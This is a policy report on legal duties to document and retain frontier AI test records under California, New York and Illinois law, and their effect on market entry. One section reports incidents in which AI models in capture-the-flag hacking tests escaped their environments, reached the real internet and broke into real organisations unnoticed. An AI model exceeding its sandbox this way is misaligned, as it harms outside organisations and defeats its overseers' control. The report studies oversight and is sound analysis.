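# Record-keeping duties for AI model testing and their effects on market entry

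## What are record-keeping duties for AI testing, and why might they matter for competition?

A record-keeping duty for AI testing is a legal obligation to write down how a test of an AI model went and to keep the document for a set time, so that a regulator, an auditor or a court can look at it later. Companies that build the most advanced models test them before release to check, for example, whether a model can break into a computer network or help someone make a biological weapon. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes the laws that California, New York and Illinois have enacted on the oversight of these models. The European Union has its own rules. Supporters of record-keeping duties want outsiders to be able to check what developers say about their models. Critics worry that the paperwork is harder for small companies than for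 large ones, and so protects the companies that already lead.

### Frontier models and pre-deployment tests

A foundation model is a general-purpose AI model, expensive to train, on which people can build many different applications. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) defines frontier models as the most capable foundation models. "Most capable" is too vague for a statute, so legislators usually set a threshold based on the computation used in training, measured in FLOPs (single arithmetic operations on a computer). The US state laws set the threshold at 10^26 operations, and "frontier model" here means a general-purpose model above it. Training computation is only a rough proxy for danger, but, as Bommasani and colleagues point out, a developer can estimate it before training starts and so knows early whether the law will apply.

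In a pre-deployment test, a developer, or someone working with the developer, evaluates a model's capabilities, behaviour or safeguards before release. One common kind is the capture-the-flag challenge, described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The testers give the model a fictional scenario and tell it that a piece of secret information, the "flag", is on another machine on the network. The model has to break in and retrieve it, by any method. Anthropic began with a set of 40 such challenges in February 2025 and has added other tests as its models improved. The more flags a model captures, the better it is at hacking, and the developer can design its safeguards accordingly.

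The test record includes which version of the model the testers used, how they set up the challenge, what the model did, how it scored and what the developer then decided. Readers need the other details to interpret the score. For example, Anthropic ran the tests just described without the filters and monitoring that accompany its public models, because it wanted to measure what the underlying model could do. Someone who knew the score but not that these protections were off could badly misjudge the product on sale.

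### Five duties that are easy to confuse

A law about the capture-the-flag test could ask for any of five things.

- To test: the developer must run the challenge, or something like it, before release.
- To document: it must write down what it ran and what happened.
- To retain: it must keep what it wrote for a retention period, which the law counts from some event such as the model's release.
- To disclose: it must give some of the information to the public or to a government body.
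- To undergo an audit: it must let an independent party examine whether it did what it was supposed to do.

Actual laws and bills combine these differently. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to publish their safety test results, follow their own safety protocol and get an audit, among other duties listed in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047*. The audit was a separate obligation in the bill's text (California Legislature, *SB 1047*), which required developers to hire a third-party auditor every year. California's 2025 law, SB 53, relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the role third parties played, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

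A summary of that sort may run to a few pages, while the material behind it may fill thousands of transcripts. A legislature could require the summary but let the developer delete the transcripts, or make the developer keep everything without requiring it to publish anything. Different parties can also be responsible for creating and keeping records. In the EU's rules for "high-risk" AI systems, a category separate from frontier models, one article requires that a system be able to log events automatically and another requires the organisation using the system to keep the logs, as *Agentic process evidence* (2026) notes.

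Audits depend heavily on retained records. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) lists the evidence an auditor would need about pre-deployment testing, including detailed results from tests of dangerous capabilities and the raw logs of red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), with the attacks the testers tried and the model's responses. An auditor can use these records to judge whether the testers pushed the model hard enough to find out what it can do. A year after the test, this is possible only if somebody kept the logs, so a duty to undergo audits will usually require some record-keeping in practice, even if the statute doesn't mention records.

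The distinctions matter for the argument about competition because the five duties have different costs. Testing takes computing power and specialists, documenting takes staff time, and retention takes secure storage. Disclosure involves lawyers, and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for outside evaluators to work with developers, warns that staff may have to review documents and redact personal data and irrelevant material before anyone else can see them. An audit adds an auditor's fee. Someone who complains about the cost of "record-keeping" may mean the cost of testing or auditing, and a developer that would have run the tests anyway doesn't save the cost of testing if the record-keeping duty is removed.

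This report is about record-keeping duties in the strict sense, meaning the duties to document and to retain records. It discusses the other three duties where they determine what a developer has to record or how much the recording costs.

### What the records are for

*Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) uses the political scientist Mark Bovens's model of accountability, in which an actor owes a forum an account of its conduct, and the forum can question the account and respond. With frontier models, the actor is the developer, and the forum may be a state attorney general, an auditor, a court or the public. Records supply the material for the account. The paper distinguishes between records *from* a system, which describe what it did, and records *about* a system, such as risk assessments and the criteria for passing a test. The transcript of a capture-the-flag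 run is a record from the system, while a memo explaining why the company released the model despite the result is a record about it. Software can save the transcript automatically, but a person has to write the memo, and this difference affects the cost of record-keeping.

The most obvious use of such records is to check a developer's public claims. If a company announces that its safeguards withstood every attack in testing, the safeguards may be strong or the attacks may have been weak, and test transcripts let an outsider tell which. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* gives this as the main benefit of reviewing internal documents, which can reveal that tests used weak attacks or skipped part of the system, and so made it look more robust than it was.

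Records also help people investigate incidents, including ones that nobody noticed at the time. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into another company's systems. Anthropic then searched the stored transcripts of 141,006 of its own test runs. It found six runs, from three incidents, in which a model had reached the real internet and gained unauthorised access to real organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April. Neither Anthropic nor the outside firm that supplied the test environment had noticed any of the three. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed either. The search took about two days, and it was possible because Anthropic had kept the transcripts rather than only the scores.

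The case is good evidence that detailed records are useful, but weaker evidence that a law is necessary to make developers keep them. Anthropic undertook the review in response to OpenAI's disclosure, not because a regulator asked for the files. Records also help only if someone reads them, and Anthropic acknowledged that it and its partner could have reviewed the transcripts more thoroughly.

A third use of records is to compare models over time. If a new model captures twice as many flags as its predecessor, it may be a better hacker, or the testers may have given it more attempts or an easier network. Without a record of the settings, no one can tell which. The three Anthropic incidents involved three different models, and only the newest stopped on its own once it recognised that its target was real. Anthropic cautioned against drawing conclusions from this because the incidents were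 not a controlled comparison. A recital to the EU AI Act, which *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) reproduces, similarly calls for comprehensible information on how high-risk systems "perform throughout their lifetime", so that authorities can trace problems and verify compliance.

Finally, records help a government hold a developer to its own promises. SB 53 makes large developers publish a frontier framework, a written account of how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow it, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine explains in *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). If a developer promises in its framework to run a particular test before every release, a prosecutor needs evidence from the time to show that it skipped the test and claimed otherwise.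 Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, complains in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Better records would make it much easier to check whether a suspicion was right, but someone would still have to become suspicious first.

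### The case for "trust but verify"

The fullest official argument for this kind of openness is in the California report, which Newsom requested in September 2024. Bommasani and colleagues call their approach "trust but verify". Developers know more than anyone else about their models, so policy should draw on their expertise. But they have commercial interests, so someone independent should be able to check their claims.

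The argument rests partly on history. Tobacco companies had their own research confirming that smoking was harmful, but they cultivated doubt in public. Lawsuits eventually exposed the internal documents, and in 1998 the four largest companies reached a settlement with payments estimated at $200 billion to $240 billion over its first 25 years. ExxonMobil's researchers likewise modelled global warming well, while the company described such projections as speculative. Bommasani and colleagues say they are not attributing the same motives to AI companies. The analogy requires only that a company can know something important about its product that outsiders cannot see. The truth about tobacco came out late, but it could come out because the documents still existed, which makes the case directly relevant to record-keeping.

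For pre-deployment tests, the report calls for openness about how rigorous an outside evaluation was, how much access the evaluators had, and whether the developer paid them. Developers had room to improve on transparency when the report appeared. It cites the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, on which major developers averaged 47% for openness about risks and 31% for openness about what they did to reduce them.

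The report also addresses the objection that transparency can replace action, with companies publishing documents that change nothing. Bommasani and colleagues accept that transparency does not guarantee accountability, so they pair it with outside evaluation and whistleblower protection. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a follow-up on California's law by Singer, Bateman and colleagues from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as an attempt to put this pairing into practice by having companies design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, and giving government bodies the power to check.

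The report argues that sharing the relevant information should be fairly cheap because companies already produce much of it for their own purposes. This seems right for a developer that has released several frontier models and has a testing department, but less clearly so for an organisation preparing its first.

### Why competition comes into it

An incumbent is a firm that already develops frontier models. An entrant is a firm or other organisation trying to start, and market entry means developing and releasing its first frontier model. A fixed cost does not grow with sales. The salary of an employee who maintains test records is mostly a fixed cost, because the work depends on how many models the company tests and hardly at all on how many customers it has.

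The worry about competition is that the same record-keeping duty weighs far more on a small firm than on a large one. If keeping test records cost $2 million a year, an invented figure, that would be 0.01% of revenue for a company with $20 billion in revenue and 10% for a company with $20 million. An entrant may have no revenue at all when it first has to pay these costs, and it has to build procedures that the incumbent set up years ago.

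Some critics go further and expect incumbents to seek out such rules. *Against AI regulatory capture*, a September 2026 opinion column in The Alpena News, cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, the former US airline regulator, which approved no new trunk carriers (major long-distance airlines) in 40 years. The column blames the airlines' control over the board. The example is a stronger warning about licensing than about record-keeping, because the board could refuse an airline permission to operate and a duty to keep records gives nobody that power.

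The basic worry does not depend on capture, though, and supporters of transparency share it. Bommasani and colleagues advise against "burdensome requirements that unfairly support incumbent players". They also cite older US laws that spare small firms some record-keeping. Businesses with less than $500,000 in annual revenue can fall outside the record-keeping rules of the Fair Labor Standards Act, and employers with at most 10 workers are partly exempt from logging workplace injuries.

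The usual reply is that record-keeping adds little to the cost of entering this market, because every entrant already needs a large budget to train a frontier model. SB 1047 used a training cost of $100 million as a threshold, and an analysis of SB 53 for the California Assembly describes the law as aimed at developers of the "most powerful and expensive models". The hypothetical $2 million for record-keeping would add 2% to a training cost of $100 million. An organisation that can raise $100 million can presumably raise another $2 million, and if it fails, the cost of chips and researchers is a more likely reason than the cost of record-keeping.

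How widely this reply applies depends on which developers the law covers. The threshold is set in operations, not dollars, so as the cost of 10^26 operations falls, the law will cover developers with smaller budgets. It also depends on whether organisations with enough computing power have money to match. A university group or a non-profit might train a large model on donated computing time and have very little cash for lawyers and compliance staff. The $100 million comparison would be wrong for such a group, because it would still have to pay for compliance even though its computing was free.

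## What does a usable record of a model test contain?

A usable record lets a reader work out what a test score means without asking the people who ran the test. Suppose a developer gives a new model 100 capture-the-flag tasks before release, with ten attempts at each, and reports a score of 33%. The numbers are invented, but the design is ordinary. In *assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, a study posted on the Alignment Forum, researchers gave nine models 71 such tasks with ten attempts at each, for a total of 6,390 runs. Many of the transcripts were longer than 10,000 words.

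### One set of runs, five scores

Say the model captures the flag on all ten attempts at 20 of the tasks, on five of the ten attempts at another 20, and on a single attempt at 30 more. It never solves the remaining 30. That gives 200 + 100 + 30 = 330 successes in 1,000 runs, hence the 33%. The developer could have reported any of these figures from the same runs:

| What counts as success | Score |
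|---|---|
| The model solves the task on all ten attempts | 20% |
| The model solves the task on a single attempt | 33% |
| The model solves the task at least once in two attempts | 42% |
| The model solves the task at least once in five attempts | 55% |
| The model solves the task at least once in ten attempts | 70% |

If the model solved a task c times out of ten, the chance that k of those attempts, picked at random, include at least one success is 1 − C(10−c, k)/C(10, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. For k = 5, the chance is 1/2 for a task that the model solved once and 251/252 for a task that it solved five times. The expected number of solved tasks is therefore 20 + 19.9 + 15, or about 55.

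All five scores are correct, but they measure different things. The 70% matters to an attacker who can see whether a break-in worked and try again if it didn't, while the 33%, or even the 20%, matters to a security firm looking for a dependable assistant. A percentage reported alone could be any of the five, and allowing five attempts instead of two would raise the score from 42% to 55% without any change in the model.

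### The model, the tasks and the set-up

The most detailed published checklist for such records is STREAM, which McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed in *STREAM (ChemBio)* after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. Its 28 criteria are for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities, but most of them apply just as well to tests of hacking capabilities.

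The record has to identify the exact version of the model. Developers test various snapshots during training, and the released model may not be among them. Earlier snapshots are often less capable, so without the version, readers can't tell whether the 33% describes the product on sale. The record also has to list the safeguards that were on. A model that refuses to attack anything will score 0% however well it can hack, so the score doesn't show what the model could do if someone got around the refusals. But McCaslin and colleagues point to two tests in which a version of an OpenAI model with safeguards scored higher than the version without, perhaps because the training that removes refusals also makes the model somewhat less capable.

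The record also needs the task set, its version and, if the testers used only some of the tasks, how they picked them. Otherwise, a developer could replace ten hard tasks with ten easy ones and report a higher score for a model that is no better at hacking. A sample task helps too. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 gave results for a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, complain that readers couldn't tell whether the questions called for recalling facts or for planning.

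A usable record describes the prompts, tools and scaffolding used in the test, because they can affect the score as much as the model does. Scaffolding is the software around a model that, for example, carries out its commands on a computer and returns the results. McCaslin and colleagues cite earlier research in which better tools, scaffolding or prompting could each raise a model's benchmark scores enough to rival those of much larger models. Without these details, readers can't tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or testers who didn't try very hard.

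The same goes for the budget, meaning how long the model may work on each attempt or how many tokens (chunks of text) it may produce. Ten short attempts might take as much computing as one long attempt and give a very different score. The number of runs that hit the limit is also worth recording. If 300 of the 670 unsuccessful runs ended because the model ran out of tokens, the 33% success rate probably underestimates what an attacker who allowed longer runs would achieve.

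### Scores, comparisons and decisions

Scoring is simple when the model either has the flag or doesn't. Written answers are harder to score, and even the format of a multiple-choice test can change the conclusion. OpenAI tested its models o3 and o1 on troubleshooting in virology laboratories, asking them to pick one correct answer per question. It reported that both scored 59%, which suggested no progress between them. Reed and colleagues recount that the test's designers later asked the same two models to pick every correct answer. This time o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so the easier format had probably hidden the difference.

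If another model grades the answers, the record should identify that model and include its instructions. McCaslin and colleagues cite evidence that AI graders can recognise answers from their own model family and mark them more generously.

A human baseline is the score that people get on the same test. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether it was good enough to worry about. Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts. The model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. (On one of the six, the experts had taken a harder version.)

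Full transcripts show how the model got its score. It may have captured a flag by breaking into the machine, or by finding a password that the testers left in a file by mistake. A model that failed may have come close, or may have used up its whole budget struggling with broken software. Transcripts also let people answer questions that nobody had thought of at the time of the test, as Anthropic did when it searched for models that had reached the real internet.

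The record should also cover failed and discarded runs. Suppose 100 of the 670 unsuccessful runs ended because the simulated network crashed. The score is 33% if the testers count those runs as failures and 37% (330 out of 900) if they drop them. Either choice is defensible, but if testers can drop runs without recording it, they can also hide embarrassing results.

The statistical uncertainty in the 33% success rate depends on what it is used to estimate. If it is used to estimate how the model would do on the same 100 tasks again, only chance variation between attempts matters, and the 95% confidence interval is about 2 percentage points either side. If it is used to estimate how good the model is at tasks of this kind, the choice of tasks matters too. Success rates vary across the tasks with a standard deviation of 38 points, so the standard error with 100 tasks is 3.8 points and the 95%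 interval is about 7 points either side. Treating the 1,000 runs as 1,000 separate tasks gives an interval of about 3 points either side, which is too wide for the first purpose and too narrow for the second.

*New Report*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists confusion between different notions of performance as a common fault in analysing benchmark results. The statistical method NIST recommends, which it tried on 22 models and three benchmarks, also estimates how hard each item is. An analyst can't estimate item difficulty from a record that keeps only the average score.

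The last item is the decision, in which someone at the company concluded that a model with a score of 33% was safe to release, or safe with certain protections. McCaslin and colleagues want developers to state which scores would count as evidence for or against a dangerous capability, and whether they chose those thresholds before or after running the test. They also ask how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and whether there were notable disagreements about what the results meant. Without these details, an auditor can see a score and a release date but not whether the score influenced the release.

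### What the software records by itself

Testing software can save much of this automatically. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, maintains Inspect, a tool for testing models. According to UK AISI's *Log Files*, the tool's documentation, Inspect writes a log for every test, even one that crashes, with the model, the settings, the number of tokens used, and the input, output and score for each item. A retry goes into a new file and leaves the old one unchanged. If someone corrects a score with Inspect's editing function, the log keeps the original value and can add the editor's name and reason. One command extracts the settings from a log, and another uses them to run the test again. Each log can take up several gigabytes of storage.

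Inspect's standard fields don't include a human baseline or the decision to release, although testers can attach notes. Writing these parts needn't take long. McCaslin and colleagues drafted specimen entries for STREAM and found that many criteria take only a few sentences. The work those sentences describe can take much longer, perhaps months if testers have to recruit 15 experts to sit the test.

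### Three levels of detail

How much of this a developer must keep depends on what an outsider should be able to do with it.

An audit is the least demanding aim. To check the 33% figure, an auditor needs the 1,000 transcripts, the settings, the scoring rule and the list of discarded runs. The auditor can then recount the successes, look for shortcuts and calculate the 70% figure that the developer didn't mention. An audit doesn't require running the model, so it is possible even after the developer has deleted the model.

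Someone repeating the test with the developer's help also needs the model, the scaffolding and the simulated networks in working order. An entry such as "network image 14, scaffolding version 3.2" can stand in the record in place of the files themselves if the developer still has both and will hand them over or run them under supervision.

An outsider repeating the test alone has to obtain the tasks, the code, the prompts, the grader, access to the same model and the money for 1,000 runs. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) accepts a test as externally reproducible only if the company has published the code and prompts. Even then, the new score will rarely match the old one exactly. In the example, a second set of runs could easily come out at 32% or 34%.

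A replication standard is a legal requirement that a record let an outside party repeat the test. It is ambiguous unless the law specifies whether the outside party may ask the developer for help. If help is allowed, the developer mostly needs good version control and the discipline to keep old material, but otherwise it may have to hand over material that it has good reasons to keep private.

### Why outsiders often can't repeat a test alone

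Some of the content is hazardous. A test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon includes questions and answers that might help someone make one, and attackers could use a record of successful attacks on a model's safeguards as instructions. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers leave such details out of public reports, show them to an independent body such as a government AI safety institute, and publish a statement from that body. This works well for audits. It could also work for repeating the test if the institute has the staff and access, but the public still has to trust the institute's statement.

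Developers also keep harmless tasks secret, because published tasks can end up in the training data of later models, which may then reproduce memorized answers. Outsiders can't easily judge how serious this problem is, because none of the 13 companies in the transparency index adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions.

Models can also become unavailable. Eight of the 13 companies kept the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of their flagship models private. Outsiders can use these models only through a company's service, and they lose access when the company retires the model. If the tested version was an unreleased snapshot or had its safeguards off, outsiders may never have had access to it. The same problem arises when a company retires a model used to grade the answers, and if that grader belonged to another company, even the developer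 may be unable to repeat the grading. Stored transcripts help because a new grader can mark the old answers, and the testers can check how often it agrees with the original grader.

Personal data is usually easier to deal with. McCaslin and colleagues let developers omit details that would identify individual graders, and nobody needs a grader's name to repeat a test. Tests built from real users' conversations are harder, since removing the personal details may change what the model has to do.

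### How complete published documentation is

Outsiders can't see a developer's internal records, so studies of test documentation count what developers publish. A company may keep excellent logs and publish very little from them.

Reed and colleagues checked three reports from spring 2025 against STREAM: those for o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose reports among the most detailed available, so their findings are closer to the best practice of the time than to the average. Of the 23 criteria they tallied, 16 were at least partly met by one or more of the reports, and the other seven by none. No report gave an example question, fully described how the testers had drawn out the model's abilities, or named a concrete finding that would have proved the company's conclusion wrong. Individual tests met fewer criteria than the three reports did together. No test in the Gemini report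 met more than five of the 19 criteria that applied to it, even partly, and the best in the Claude report met 11 of 23. The companies wrote these reports before STREAM existed, so they weren't failing to follow it.

Wan and colleagues cover more companies in less depth. Of the 13 companies, 12 published tests of what their models could do, but only AI21 Labs and IBM published the code and prompts. Just four tested for risks before release and published the results on release, and outsiders could reproduce only IBM's results. The average openness score across all topics fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but 55 of the 100 questions were new, so harder questions may explain much of the fall.

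AI21 Labs, a startup, published more of what an outsider would need than OpenAI or Google did, so small size evidently doesn't prevent good documentation. But AI21 Labs had an easier job than a frontier developer would. In 2024 it reported a training run of 6 × 10^23 operations, less than a hundredth of the threshold in the US state laws, and it releases its weights, so outsiders can obtain the model.

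The largest and most recent count is in *EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), which collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. At least one basic setting, such as the token limit or the temperature (which controls how random a model's answers are), was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure. The token limit was missing for 95.6%. For tests of agents, which are models that use tools over many steps, as in a hacking test, the plan and the limits of the test were missing every time. In 180 cases where both the developer and an outsider had reported on the same model and benchmark, the developers supplied none of the basic settings and the outsiders supplied 16.6% of them on average.

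These figures probably make frontier developers look worse than they are. Much of the collection comes from public leaderboards, which often list little more than a name and a score, and few of the results come from the kind of safety tests the new laws cover. The finding about agents is still a concern because the budget and set-up strongly affect scores in those tests.

Official guidance on recording agent tests is also still early. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft of voluntary practices in January 2026 for choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. The best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI institutes, does not cover red teaming or agent tests, although many of its practices also apply to agents. For designing scaffolding and isolated test environments, it refers readers to sources including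 the NIST draft and a protocol from the evaluation organisation METR. A developer preparing its first hacking test would have to compile its own list of what to record.

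## What test records do US laws require?

None of the three state laws on frontier models requires a developer to keep the full record of a safety test. California's legislature passed such a requirement in 2024, but Governor Newsom vetoed the bill. New York enacted nearly the same clause in December 2025 and repealed it three months later. The laws in California, New York and Illinois now mainly require large developers to publish summaries of their test results and to keep whatever they black out of the published version.

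### The clause in SB 1047

The clause first appeared in SB 1047, a bill that the California Legislature passed in August 2024. Before releasing a model, a developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The developer would also have had to record the tests and results used in that assessment, with "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure", and keep those records for as long as the model was available, plus five years. A company that withdrew a model in March 2029 would have had to keep its records until March 2034.

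This replication standard required the developer to make the procedure repeatable, not the score, so a second set of runs that came out at 34% instead of 33% would not have shown a violation. The developer had to record the information "as and when reasonably possible", which seems to rule out reconstructing the record years later but would also excuse some gaps. The clause doesn't specify whether the third parties could ask the developer for help, so it's unclear how much of the testing material the developer would have had to store.

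The clause also covered only tests that the developer used in its assessment. On a narrow reading, a developer that ran two hacking tests and relied only on the one with the lower score could have thrown away the records of the other. A court might have read the clause more broadly, but the legislature could have avoided the problem by covering every test of dangerous capabilities.

In SB 1047, the phrase "third parties" set how detailed the test records had to be but didn't give any third party a right to see them. The attorney general could request the developer's unredacted safety protocol and audit report, but the bill had no such provision for the test records. The most likely outside readers of those records were auditors, because the bill required annual audits from 2026 and let auditors see any unredacted material they needed. The company's chief technology officer or someone more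 senior also had a personal reason to want good records, because they had to sign an annual statement of compliance and describe the testing behind it.

Poor record-keeping alone would have had fairly mild consequences. The attorney general could have asked a court to order the developer to comply. The bill's large fines would have applied only if a violation caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. They could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation and 30% for later ones. Good records could have helped a developer in court, because the rigour of its documentation was one factor in judging whether it had taken reasonable care.

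Newsom vetoed the bill after major lobbying campaigns by the technology industry, as MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* recounts.

### New York enacts the clause and repeals it

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act reused the California wording almost exactly. AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) reproduces the text that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on December 19, 2025. The act required large developers to record their tests in enough detail for third parties to repeat the procedure, and to keep the records for as long as the model was deployed, plus five years.

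The legislature had already narrowed the clause once. An earlier version on the New York State Senate's website covered tests used in "any assessment" of the model, while the signed version covered only those used in assessments that the act or the developer's own safety protocol required. This gave developers some control over the duty, since a test that their protocol didn't call for might not count. They couldn't avoid the duty altogether, because the protocol had to describe in detail how they would test for an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

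New York's penalties for poor records were much tougher than California's would have been. New York's attorney general could seek up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. These fines applied to any breach of the section containing the record clause, even if no one was hurt.

Governors of New York often sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will soon pass a set of agreed changes, known as a chapter amendment. Andrews reported in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the agreed text weakened the duties the legislature had passed and closely followed California's SB 53. The changes came after pressure from the technology industry. So for a few months, the version of the act Hochul had signed circulated alongside the one she had negotiated.

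Hochul signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* repeals and replaces the whole article that contained the replication clause. The new article has no replication standard and no general duty to record tests or keep the results. Its only retention duty requires developers to keep for five years any information they redact from a published document.

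The original act was due to take effect on March 19, the ninetieth day after it became law. Eight days later, Hochul signed the amendment that postponed it to January 1, 2027. The replication clause may therefore have technically been in force for about a week, though this is unlikely to have affected anyone.

Readers of law-firm summaries could easily miss the repeal. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the new five-year duty correctly, but lists only three changes to the act: who counts as a large developer, the size of the penalties and the starting date. Some older alerts describe rules that no longer apply. One in the National Law Review describes a duty to keep unredacted safety protocols while a model is deployed and for five years afterwards, and defines critical harm as death or serious injury to at least 100 people or $1 billion of damage. The amended act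 has no such protocol, and its main concept is "catastrophic risk", which involves more than 50 people or more than $1 billion of damage. A startup that relied on the old alert would budget for records that New York no longer requires.

### What the three laws now require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has been in force since January 2026. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on July 6, 2026. DLA Piper (2026) describes the three state laws as very similar apart from Illinois's audits. All three define a large frontier developer as one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

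| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, as amended) | Illinois (Safety Measures Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Every frontier developer publishes | A basic transparency report with each new model | Same | Same |
| Large developers also write and publish | A frontier framework; summaries of risk assessments and their results | Same | Same, with the summaries in machine-readable form; a summary and redacted copy of each audit report |
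| Developers keep | Information redacted from published documents, for five years | Same | Same; large developers also keep the unredacted audit report for deployment plus five years |
| Large developers send to the state | Summaries of risk assessments on internal use, normally every three months, to the Office of Emergency Services | Same, to a new office in the Department of Financial Services | Same, to the state emergency management agency; also the redacted audit report, to the agency and the attorney general |
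| Every frontier developer reports serious safety incidents | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Maximum fine, for large developers only | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | Same as New York |
| State fees, for large developers only | None | A share of the office's costs | A share of the agency's costs |

None of the laws prescribes a particular test. A large developer must describe in its framework, among other things, how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, how the results affect the decision to release it, and how it uses outside evaluators. The developer chooses the tests, writes them into the framework and must then follow it.

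A frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue only has to publish the basic transparency report, which contains no test results. The report must give the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. The developer must keep anything it redacts, but there is probably little in this report to redact. An entrant below the revenue threshold therefore has almost no duty to keep test records under the three laws.

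In Illinois, transparency reports seem to be due from January 2027, because the act attaches its 2028 start date only to the framework and the audits. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before Pritzker signed the bill, puts the start of transparency reporting in 2028. Large developers have to summarise assessments made under a framework that Illinois won't require for another year, but a company that complies with California's law will already have one.

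### Fees and fines

Developers pay no fee under California's SB 53. In New York and Illinois, a large developer must file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. The statement lists the developer's names, addresses, main owners and contact people. The developer must renew it every two years in New York and every year in Illinois, or sooner if the details change. The requirement is much closer to registration than to a licence, because neither act requires test results in the statement or gives the state grounds to reject a complete one.

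The developers that file share the cost of running the scheme "pro rata", but neither act sets an amount or specifies how to calculate the shares. As a hypothetical example, suppose the New York office costs $3 million a year and six developers share the bill. An equal split would charge each one $500,000, which is 0.08% of revenue for a company that earns $600 million and 0.0025% for one that earns $20 billion. A split in proportion to revenue would charge both the same percentage. An equal split would favour the largest companies, but even then the fee would be small compared with the revenue of any company that has to pay it.

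A developer that fails to file its statement can face a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 over a year, plus any fee it owes. Fines for more serious violations are higher but still modest for large frontier developers, since a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of any such company's annual revenue.

None of the three laws lists failing to keep records among the conduct that can lead to these larger fines. All three penalise a large developer that fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited false or misleading statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. Illinois also penalises failing to have an audit. An attorney general could perhaps argue that a redacted document isn't "compliant" unless the developer has kept the text it removed, but the wording supports this only to a limited extent.

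### What a developer can throw away

A large developer's framework might promise a hacking test before every release. If the developer makes 1,000 attempts, calculates a success rate of 33% and publishes a short, unredacted summary with that figure and its conclusion that the model is safe to release, California's law and New York's amended act would let it delete the transcripts, the settings and the list of discarded runs the next day, unless its framework or some other law required it to keep them.

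Now suppose the same developer publishes a longer summary and redacts a paragraph on how the model broke into one of the simulated networks. It has to keep that paragraph for five years, but not the transcripts behind it. If the summary had never included the paragraph, the developer would have had nothing to keep. A company that wanted to keep as little as possible would therefore write short summaries and redact nothing, which would work against a legislature's goal of transparency.

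An investigator can use the redacted paragraph to learn what the company withheld from the public and judge whether it had a good reason, but needs the transcripts to find out whether the 33% was right. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act would have required records much closer to the transcripts. Neither mentioned transcripts by name, though, and a developer might have argued that outsiders could repeat the procedure without them.

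Another weak point is that SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act don't give officials a specific right to see the redacted information on request. An attorney general who wanted it would have to use general investigative powers or demand it in a lawsuit.

Large developers still have legal reasons to keep more than this minimum. If a company promises in its framework to store test transcripts for three years, deleting them after one year would violate the framework and could lead to a fine. The company could drop the promise, but if the change was material, it would have to publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

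The ban on false statements gives developers another reason to keep test records. All three laws exempt good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances, and records from the time are the obvious way to show that a statement qualifies. But this incentive is weakest where records would be most useful, because a company that suspects its tests were poor may prefer not to have the transcripts when someone questions its summary.

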